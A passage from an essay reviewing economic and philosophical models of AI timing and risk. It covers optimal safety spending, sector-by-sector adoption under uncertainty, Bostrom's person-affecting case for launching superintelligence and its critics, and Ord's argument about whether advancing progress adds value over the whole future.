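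All of this depends on the hazard falling at the assumed rate. If it fell by only 1 percent a year, a long pause would be much harder to justify. Houlden also points out that a pause would improve safety only if people invested in safety research while it lasted.

### Paying for the risk to fall

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how large that investment should be. He assumes that AI will arrive on a fixed date, about ten years away, and will bring a one-off risk of extinction. Until then people can give up some of their consumption each year to reduce the risk. They should do so until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income they spend, this condition becomes

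s / (1 − s) = ε × δ × V

Here δ is the extinction risk, V is the value of the rest of a person's life measured in years of consumption, and ε is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent. A $10 million value of life and yearly consumption of $56,000 give a V of about 180. With a 1 percent risk and a cautious guess of 0.01 for ε, people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing it.

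In the full model, ε depends on how much people already spend. Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent with no spending and that unlimited spending could eliminate only half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. With η = 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation includes only the lives of people who already exist.

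| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Five years until AI arrives | 16.9% | 0.78% |
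| Twenty years until AI arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. This shows that people will pay heavily to avoid small risks of death, though Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

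The two inputs that describe what safety spending achieves are the weakest, since nobody has measured either. If only a tenth of the risk were avoidable instead of half, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in one-third. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

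The rows for five and twenty years show roughly how much extra time would reduce the risk. Delaying AI's arrival from five years away to ten lowers the remaining risk by 0.11 percentage points, and another ten years lowers it by only 0.05. In the earlier example, a one-year delay had to reduce the risk by 0.16 points to be worthwhile. The two models aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that a few more years of safety spending would not justify a delay on their own. The delay would also have to make the spending more productive or let people learn something new about the danger.

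### Learning which uses do harm

A planner who doesn't know how dangerous AI is may want to wait for evidence. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, where each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses, which would come to light in a "disaster" at a random date. Sectors that haven't switched by then escape the harm. Some of those that have switched can't go back, and they suffer lasting damage that grows with the technology's capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

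Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful and that, if it is, disaster strikes at a hazard of 10 percent a year. After ten quiet years the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 8 percent, and after twenty to about 3 percent. A sector should switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lifetime loss in that case

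The extra output grows as the new technology pulls ahead, while the chance of disaster falls. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should therefore switch early, and the most dangerous ones should wait. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when people are reasonably sure that no disaster is coming.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. When the potential damage is large, faster growth increases the eventual damage. It also makes the distant future more important relative to the present, so a short delay matters less. In Jones's first model, faster growth is a reason to use AI for longer. The results differ because Jones assumes that extinction is equally likely whether AI brings rapid or slow growth, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does more damage.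 Their assumption seems reasonable for cyberattacks and disinformation, two of the harms they have in mind.

Their result concerns the use of AI more than its development. In their model, the technology keeps improving and evidence about harm keeps arriving at the same rate even if nobody adopts it. A halt to training more capable models would stop the improvement and might stop some of the evidence. The model therefore supports keeping AI out of particular sectors much more directly than a general pause. It also gives governments a reason to intervene, because firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. The right tax for each sector would correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough would still help.

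Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. But the economist Joshua Gans (2024) finds that faster adoption is generally better if people discover harms mainly by using AI, because a delay then also delays the discoveries.

Suppose, for example, that a technology's yearly damage and the speed at which people discover the harm are both proportional to use. Suppose also that people can abandon the technology as soon as they discover the harm. If a tenth of the economy adopts it, the yearly damage is a tenth as large, but discovery takes ten times as long on average. Leaving discounting aside, the expected damage before discovery is the same as if everyone had adopted at once, so slow adoption postpones the benefits without reducing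 the harm.

The balance changes if people can't abandon the technology. Harm then continues after it is discovered in every sector that has adopted the technology, so it is better to discover it in a small trial. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. He also wants governments to make adoption easier to reverse, which would limit the damage from discovering a harm late. He warns that uncertainty about regulation can discourage innovation. In one case he cites, patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it appeared that product liability might be extended.

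Gans's argument applies to harms that people survive. If a small trial shows that chatbots make students learn less, schools can respond. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so if the main danger is a system that takes control, using AI can help only by first producing warning signs, such as failed attempts to take control. The case for faster adoption then depends on whether such warnings would come in time and whether people would act on them.

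### What the models take as given

None of these models predicts when transformative AI will raise growth or by how much. Jones simply chooses a growth rate of 10 percent. Growiec and Prettner tie growth to the accumulation of computing hardware at 20 to 30 percent a year, but they assume that energy and other inputs never run short. An error in the growth rate would matter a great deal with log utility, but hardly at all with more sharply curved utility (η = 2), where even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. For a question about timing, an error in the start date may matter even more. If growth takes a decade to respond to AI, a year's delay today forgoes less than these models suggest.

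The hazard is also assumed, with weaker support. Jones's first paper treats it as fixed, while Houlden's extension and Jones's work on spending assume it falls at a guessed rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth might lower the total risk by getting people through a dangerous period sooner. If they are right, the sign of the effect is uncertain as well as its size.

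The calculations of acceptable risk assume that somebody is in control. Jones's planner can switch the AI off after four and a half years and keep everything it has produced. Growiec and Prettner think that a takeover would be irreversible, and that a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually tolerant of danger will probably decide whether to risk one. Jones expects laboratories to impose large costs on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Models of technology races show that competition also complicates the case for waiting. A 14-year pause may be best for a planner who governs the whole world, but if a single country paused that long, its rivals might build the AI without making it any safer.

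## Timing measured in the lives of people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, could cure ageing and disease, then people who die waiting for it lose much more than a few years of higher income. Jones's model captures part of this loss, since halving the death rate raises the extinction risk his planner would accept from about 5 to 29 percent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats this loss as the main harm of delay. He asks when the world should launch superintelligence under the person-affecting view, which he takes to count only the interests of people who already exist. This is surprising because Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

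### Now or never

Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This risk is about 0.07 percent, and someone who faced it every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

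(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent.

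The 97 percent figure follows almost entirely from the assumption about medicine. If survivors live 35 times as long, a 1-in-35 chance of surviving is enough to break even. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the break-even risk of death would be 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if life also became twice as good, and 93 percent if it became ten times as good.

Bostrom compares the launch to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because people who decline to play are safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

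### How long to wait

A heart patient might still do well to wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, the average person who waits a year has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. Meanwhile, safety research reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone. Suppose it removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. When the risk is 50 percent, a year of research removes five percentage points, which is well worth the wait. When the risk is 10 percent, it removes only one point, which isn't. People should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to

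p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). If the risk starts at p₀ and p₀ is above p*, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ / p*)

The table shows the results for several starting risks. With no safety progress, r is zero and p* is the same 97 percent as before.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at or below | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
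|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the paper prints a delay of 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.

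Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, waiting ten years lowers it only to 45 percent, and on Bostrom's assumptions 22 percent of people die in the meantime. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it reaches half a percent after two years, and further waiting can reduce it very little. Long delays make sense when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough for waiting to reduce the risk substantially.

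Binder had derived a similar rule in 2021 for someone who wants humanity to survive. As Bostrom explains, Binder weighed state risk, which accumulates while humanity remains vulnerable, against transition risk, which comes from the launch itself. The best date is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background risk of extinction. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the transition risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

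The average person in Bostrom's model would launch once the transition risk fell to 19 percent, because a person's yearly chance of dying is 25 times as high as this background risk. If the transition risk starts at 20 percent, Binder's rule gives a delay of 29 years and Bostrom's gives eight months. The two rules have almost the same form, so nearly all of this disagreement comes from whose death each rule counts as the harm of waiting.

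Even for people now alive, 2.5 percent a year overstates the loss from a short delay. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. This rate is far below 2.5 percent because most people are young. With 0.75 percent in the formula and safety improving by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk falls to about 6 percent. Starting from 20 percent, they should wait about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, which would shorten the best delay somewhat, but it would still be years long.

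### Impatience and very long lives

These calculations give a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as one next year. Bostrom also tries a pure time preference rate of 3 percent a year. The 40 expected years without superintelligence then count as about 18, and the 1,400 years with it as about 33. The gain shrinks from 35-fold to less than twofold, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 to 44 percent. With the Treasury's time preference rate of 0.5 percent, that limit would be 81 percent.

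Discounting also lengthens the best delay. People facing a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year should launch immediately if they don't discount the future, but should wait 29 years if they discount it at 3 percent a year. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high, but that is true only if safety improves fairly quickly.

Impatience can also favour an earlier launch, if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer. An impatient person cares less about surviving for centuries but more about starting the better life soon. Suppose safety improves by 10 percent a year. If life after the launch is only as good as today's, a time preference of 3 percent lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19 to 15 percent. If life is ten times as good, it raises that risk from 19 to 32 percent.

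People may also value a year in their second thousand less than a year in their first hundred. Bostrom represents this with a curved utility function in which a life of x years is worth x^0.74. This curvature is separate from η, which describes consumption. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, time preference is 3 percent, and life is twice as good after the launch, the curvature lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

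The exponent is typical of estimates in health economics, but it implies a strong appetite for risk. Someone with this utility function would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and twice their remaining lifespan, but would accept one for slightly more than two and a half times. Without discounting, they would accept a 93 percent risk of death for 1,400 years of life. Nobody has had to make such a choice, so the estimates are weak evidence of how people would value a life of that length. Jones's results for infinite consumption have the same weakness.

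### Speeding up first and pausing later

Bostrom's simplest timing model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety improves at a steady rate. His more detailed version begins before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems, and the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once AGI exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent at first, then 25 percent for about a year, and then more slowly, eventually reaching 2 percent a year.

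If the period of fastest safety progress lasted three months, the first fifteen months after the arrival of AGI would reduce the risk by about 44 percent, as much as five and a half years of earlier work at 10 percent a year. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan therefore includes a pause of months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely. When the planner can also speed up the period before AGI, doing so is often best, because safety improves faster once AGI exists.

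He then drops the assumption that people know how dangerous the system is. Researchers run a pass-or-fail test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. These tests can separate a terrible system from a tolerable one, but they can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. The planner now launches soon after good results and keeps working after bad ones, rather than picking a date in advance.

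The advice to hurry depends on a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, which is assumed rather than measured. If safety improved just as quickly before AGI, there would be no reason to postpone the waiting until after it arrives. The advice also requires that somebody be able to pause at the critical moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. If the leaders hurried and then couldn't pause, they would lose the earlier years of safety work and gain nothing in return.

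Bostrom also worries that an imposed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes, let computing power build up for a sudden leap afterwards, or become permanent. He considers a government moratorium more prone to these failures than a voluntary pause by the leading developer. An international ban might prevent some of them, but it would be harder to end and would need an enforcement system with its own dangers. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers is, but they are reasons to look closely at how a pause would work.

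### Whether the cures arrive, and who gets them

Bostrom's model switches to the lower death rate on launch day. Yet he expects medical gains from AI just short of AGI to arrive slowly, because clinical trials are slow and new treatments take even longer to reach the whole world. If similar obstacles delayed the gains from superintelligence by 20 years, the now-or-never limit without discounting would fall only from 97 to 95 percent, because people who lived to receive the treatments would still live so long. With 3 percent time preference, it would fall from 44 to 21 percent.

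How far the treatments extend life matters more. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years and safety progress cut the risk by 10 percent a year, people should wait to launch until the risk fell to about 6 percent. That would take nearly eleven years from a starting risk of 20 percent, and nineteen and a half from 50 percent.

Progress against ageing might also come without superintelligence, and fewer people would then die while waiting for it. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then add less to their risk of death than waiting ten years does today. Readers who debated the paper with him online complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it could change the best date considerably.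 Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that this progress has been slow so far. Because he gives no probability for the breakthrough, his main results are best read as applying to a world in which superintelligence is the only route to a much longer life.

The average of 40 remaining years also combines people with very different interests. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the timing formula implies that someone with eight years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait 14 years. Bostrom expects that, if people consider only their own prospects, those who are old, ill or poor will prefer an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable.

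He argues that giving extra weight to the worse off therefore favours an earlier date. People in poor countries have slightly fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because they die younger, even though their average age is lower.

The argument changes if a life of about 70 years is already full and further years add little. The young then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study supports his view that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't measure how much they would value another thousand years.

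This all assumes that everybody gets the treatments. Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that some countries or companies would benefit more than others. Suppose only a tenth of people gained 1,400 years and everyone else gained nothing. Average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and the now-or-never condition would allow an extinction risk of up to 77 percent. Nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit. If the poor were among them, the argument from priority to the worse off would fail completely.

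### Counting only people who already exist

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies at the launch. One critic pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then score the same as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the second worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

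Bostrom replied that he had never meant 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk. The figure shows only that, on the stated assumptions, launching at any lower risk raises life expectancy. He added that his later models include considerations missing from the first, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a dangerous technology to proceed. But the critic noted that large risks can be acceptable under the later models too. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, and the future is not discounted, the best time to launch under those models is after about nine years, when the chance of extinction is 32 percent.

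A little concern for later generations changes the result a great deal. The same critic proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date for people who care only about themselves is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be 6 percent. Waiting for this much safer launch reduces their expected lifespan comparatively little, because expected lifespan changes slowly around the best date.

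Several critics objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to thrive, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people would hurry for their parents' sake. This argument doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive.

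In the online debate, he said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments act much more as if they served existing citizens than all possible future people. His critics accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but denied that people are indifferent to extinction. This distinction matters because, in the 10 percent example, modest concern is enough to move the date by a decade.

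The simple timing model does not seem to imply that a society that only ever counted the living would postpone the launch for ever. A critic suggested that it would, since each year's population would calculate the same delay afresh. But in the model, the risk at which people should launch stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls, so if the best delay is three years now, it will be two years next year. Bostrom sees a more realistic danger of endless postponement if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

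In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for acceleration while leaving himself able to answer critics of the policy that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is also responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postpone the analysis of future generations, and fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

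Bostrom warns at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect the best timeline all things considered, and he states in the conclusion that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" there as a possible practical upshot, and a reader could easily remember the slogan without the moral assumption behind it.

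Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but thinks its developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation would raise life expectancy, and people with decades to live may reasonably refuse.

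## Whether arriving earlier adds value over the whole future

Bostrom's timing model counts only people who already exist. Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that counting everyone who will ever live doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for faster progress, even though more people would share the benefits. If people reach every stage of the future a year sooner, life is better at almost every date, but the total value of the future can still fall if humanity also ends a year sooner.

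### What a one-year advancement adds or removes

Let q(t) be the quality of life in year t. The value of the future is again the area under the curve from today (year 0) to humanity's end in year T. Suppose science, the economy, institutions and moral norms all jump ahead by a years. People then skip the first a years of the old path and start from what would have followed. The skipped part is about q(0) high and a years wide, so it was worth about a × q(0).

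The rest of the calculation depends on why humanity's future ends. If an asteroid will strike in year T whatever people do, they reach the old final level a years early and spend the time left over at roughly that level. The change in total value is then

end fixed: a × (q(T) − q(0))

But the end might come from something people do, such as inventing a weapon that destroys them soon afterwards. Advancing progress brings that invention forward too, and nothing replaces the years they skipped:

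end moves: −a × q(0)

Economists would call the fixed end exogenous and the moving end endogenous. Both formulas are approximations that work well if quality of life changes little within *a* years.

Suppose that quality of life rises in a straight line from 1 today to 5 in year 100, when the future ends. The total is 300. A one-year advancement raises quality of life by 0.04 at every date. If the end stays in year 100, the total rises by 4. If the end moves to year 99, the gain is just under 4, but people lose the final year, which was worth just under 5. The total falls by about 1, which is the value of the first year, the one the advancement skipped. Ord compares this to an album that gets better as it goes on. Someone who skips an early track reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

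The length of the future doesn't affect these results, which depend only on the levels today and at the end. If the same rise from 1 to 5 took 10,000 years, the yearly improvement would be a hundredth as large but last a hundred times as long, so a one-year advancement would still add 4 or remove 1. If the final level were below today's, an advancement would do harm even with a fixed end.

The 100-year example also gives values for other changes in timing:

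| Change | End stays in year 100 | End moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Everything one year earlier | +4 | −1 |
| Everything one year later | −4 | +1 |
| Progress 1% faster for good | +2 | −3 |
| A one-year lead that disappears after 50 years | +2 | +2 |

If the end moves, a permanent speed-up does more harm than a one-year advancement, because people pass through every stage more quickly, including the best ones. A temporary lead is good in both columns because life has already improved from 1 to 3 by the time the lead disappears, and the final years are the same as they would have been without it.

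The moving-end results assume that life today is worth having. A reader of Ord's article objected that the suffering of animals on factory farms may outweigh the good in human lives. In that case, if progress will eventually end factory farming, skipping a year of the present would be an improvement. Ord replied that this could well be correct, though it is very different from what advocates of progress usually argue.

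### How likely a fixed end has to be

Ord's examples of a fixed end are the sun burning out, a supervolcano and an asteroid. The end would instead move with progress if humanity ran out of resources early, declined through bureaucracy or decadence, or destroyed itself in a nuclear war. He doesn't estimate which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He objects that the usual case for progress never considers whether it also brings the end closer. Historians have good evidence that progress has made people's lives longer and richer, but neither that evidence nor Clancy's estimates, which follow incomes for 25 or 300 years, can show whether this is happening.

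Someone who is unsure can weigh the two outcomes. If p is the chance that the end is fixed, an advancement has positive expected value when

p × q(T) > q(0)

In the example, life at the end is five times as good as today, so a 20 percent chance that the end date is fixed is enough for arriving earlier to add value in expectation. Ord uses a tenfold improvement, for which 10 percent is enough, and calls this a promising way to rescue the expected value of progress.

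The blog post *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives a similar reply. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, badly governed and confined to one planet, and it probably ended early. Most of the value should therefore lie in civilisations that survive until something external ends them. Faster progress helps in those cases, so it is better in expectation even if the two kinds of ending are equally likely.

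Ord's formula supports only part of this reply. Under the formula, a one-year advancement is worth more if the final period of surviving civilisations is much better or more populous, but not if they merely last longer. According to the post, self-inflicted endings might also be far more likely than fixed ones, for example 15 times as likely. The chance of a fixed end would then be about 6 percent, and the final years would have to be more than 16 times as good as the present for an advancement to add value.

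A larger weakness in the bet is the assumption that faster progress changes only the date of a self-inflicted end. If hurrying also makes such an end more likely, people risk losing the whole future, not just one year of it. The post acknowledges this danger, since doing something quickly usually means less reflection and more sloppiness.

### Why economists rarely notice the end

Many growth models have no end date. In the example without an end, an advancement makes life 0.04 better every year and nobody loses a final year. Ord finds this troublingly similar to a Ponzi scheme. People in each year receive benefits that would have gone to people a year later, who receive theirs from the year after that, and no one goes without because there is always another year.

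Pure time preference also hides the problem, by giving less weight to whatever comes last. In the example where the end moves from year 100 to year 99, people gain 3.96 along the way and lose 4.98 at the end, before any discounting. With time preference of 1 percent a year, the gains are worth 2.5 and the loss only 1.8, so a planner would approve the advancement. The Treasury's rate of 0.5 percent is just high enough to make the gains exceed the loss. In a much longer future, either rate would reduce the final loss to almost nothing.

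For people who think time preference is justified, this isn't a mistake. Ord replies that they can then no longer claim that faster progress makes the future better overall, only that society may care less about the people who lose. He describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

One reader in an online discussion, *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, suggested a better reason for discounting. Nobody knows how long humanity will survive, so the rate should be at least slightly above zero. That is reasonable if the danger comes from asteroids. But a fixed allowance for catastrophe, like the Treasury's, doesn't work when a policy changes the risk, as an advancement does if it makes a dangerous technology arrive sooner. Using the same discount rate with and without the advancement would assume that it doesn't change when humanity ends, which is the point in dispute.

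### A year of delay against a chance of survival

Two decades before Ord's article, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, examined what may be the largest possible loss from delay. Advanced technology could support a vast number of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year that humanity delays settling it means that an enormous number of potential lives are never lived. Bostrom supposes that our local supercluster of galaxies contains 10^13 stars and that ten billion people could live around each, or 10^23 people at any one time. If people could live as computer simulations, a century of delay would forgo about 10^38 lives.

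Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development, not its pace. A settled universe might last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose very little of that time. If settlement would last *T* years, a delay of *a* years loses a fraction *a*/*T*. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the probability of success by at least that much. When *T* is a billion years, raising the probability by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure for the same increase is over ten million years.

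The huge populations cancel out of this comparison because they appear on both sides, but the length of the future still matters. For a species that lasts a million years, Ord calculates that advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near-term risks. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. But if humanity had only 500 good years ahead, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of just five years. So people who accept the same estimate of AI risk could still disagree about a ten-year pause if they expect futures of different lengths.

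In Bostrom's argument, delay loses value because the future has what amounts to a fixed end: the stars burn out on their own schedule, however early people reach them. If people were instead going to destroy themselves at a certain stage of technology, putting that stage off by a year would lose nothing and would give them an extra year at the present level. According to the EA Forum topic page *Astronomical waste*, writers often use that phrase in another sense, for the loss if humanity never expands at all.

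### Christiano's objection to general progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, criticised the case for progress about ten years before Ord. He accepts that better technology improves people's lives and helps them to invent more, and he thinks progress should be an overwhelming concern for anyone who cares only about the next few generations. But he argues that progress must stop long before humanity ends. Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10^86, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of our descendants may therefore live after progress has stopped, and they will be about equally well off whether it took a century more or less.

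He imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People in the nineteenth century would have had much better lives, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. He thinks they would not have been much safer either. Technology helps people solve problems, but people also create most of the problems that could permanently change their future, and faster progress speeds up those problems almost as much as the solutions.

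A reader pointed out that this isn't quite neutral. If the final date is fixed, replacing a year of the present with another year of a far better world could be very valuable. Christiano agreed, but thought that small changes in the probability of having a long future mattered much more. Ord has drawn the same distinction. If progress levels off, preventing extinction matters more than speeding up progress, but speeding up is harmful only if it also makes the final date earlier.

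The strongest objection to Christiano concerns natural dangers. The timing of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on human progress, but a more advanced society has a better chance of deflecting the asteroid. Ord replies that there is little natural risk to remove. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and he puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

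That is tiny, but not obviously negligible when so much is at stake. If an advancement brought complete protection a year sooner, it could raise the chance of survival by up to 1 in 100,000. For a future of a million years at today's quality, this is worth up to ten years, more than the one year lost when the end also comes a year sooner. But an equal increase in the risk from human technology would cancel the benefit, and Ord thinks that progress has been adding larger risks than those it could remove. Christiano adds that preparing directly for natural disasters would almost certainly achieve more than speeding up everything in the hope of being ready.

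### Whether the effects last

Another objection is that nobody can predictably shift events thousands of years away. One critic of Ord's article argued that the measurable benefits of any intervention fade within a few centuries at most. He found it very hard to believe that progress today could cause a huge loss in the distant future.

Ord answered that the quality of life in the year 3000 depends mainly on how far civilisation has developed by then, not on the date itself, so if the whole of civilisation moved a year ahead, he sees no reason for the lead to disappear. Another reader showed that the argument doesn't require a predictable future. If progress rises and falls at random, and the chance of extinction in any year depends only on the level people have reached, then jumping to a higher level loses, on average, whatever value they would have enjoyed on the way there, unless they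 were quite likely to go extinct before reaching it. Ord's chapter allows for a similar exception when an advancement avoids the danger in the years it skips.

A lead in a single field is more likely to fade, because the other fields hold it back. If it fades, the usual case for progress becomes stronger. The last row of the table shows that a temporary lead is good whatever causes the end, provided life is still improving when the lead disappears. So the critic's doubts about long-run effects are a reason to trust ordinary growth accounting rather than to reject faster progress.

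The same reasoning applies to a pause in AI development. If the world caught up completely after 20 years, a one-year pause in the example would reduce total value by about 0.8, because quality of life would have risen from 1 to 1.8 by then. The pause would not postpone the end of the future, so it would add no value there, and any benefit would have to come from making the transition safer.

### Delay and stagnation

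Ord's argument is about small shifts in the timing of progress, and he says it doesn't directly undermine the view that progress is better than stasis. In the example, a world stuck at today's level for 100 years has a total value of 100 instead of 300. If the end date is fixed, this loss is about fifty times the loss from a one-year delay. The case against stagnation, like Cowen's argument from compounding, therefore applies to a short pause only if the pause might become permanent.

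Some defenders of progress think that a society that stops progressing would decline within decades or centuries, leaving people more exposed to every kind of danger. Ord finds one version of this argument plausible, that the world is more stable with steady growth of 3 to 5 percent. But he notes that this would support faster growth when the economy is growing at 2 percent, and might count against it at 5 percent. So the argument doesn't easily support bringing forward a technology that people expect to raise growth to 10 or 30 percent.

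The moving-end model has strange implications for long delays. Each year of waiting adds another year at the current level, so a stagnant world that lasted more than 300 years would have more total value than the path that rises to 5 and then ends. Ord's formulas describe small changes, and applying them to centuries of waiting assumes that a stagnant society would remain stable and that nothing else would destroy it.

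If people do wait, the timing of the wait also matters. An extra year today adds 1 unit of value, while an extra year just before the end adds almost 5. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* suggests that the ideal might be to stop just short of the technology that would kill us and stay there for a while. That would require people to recognise the last safe moment and be able to stop then.

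### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Real policies almost never advance everything at once. When a government funds vaccines or computer chips, courts and schools don't improve at the same rate. Ord therefore proposes differential progress, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Bostrom had earlier described a version limited to technology. Changing the order in which things arrive can affect how good the future is and how long it lasts, as well as when events happen.

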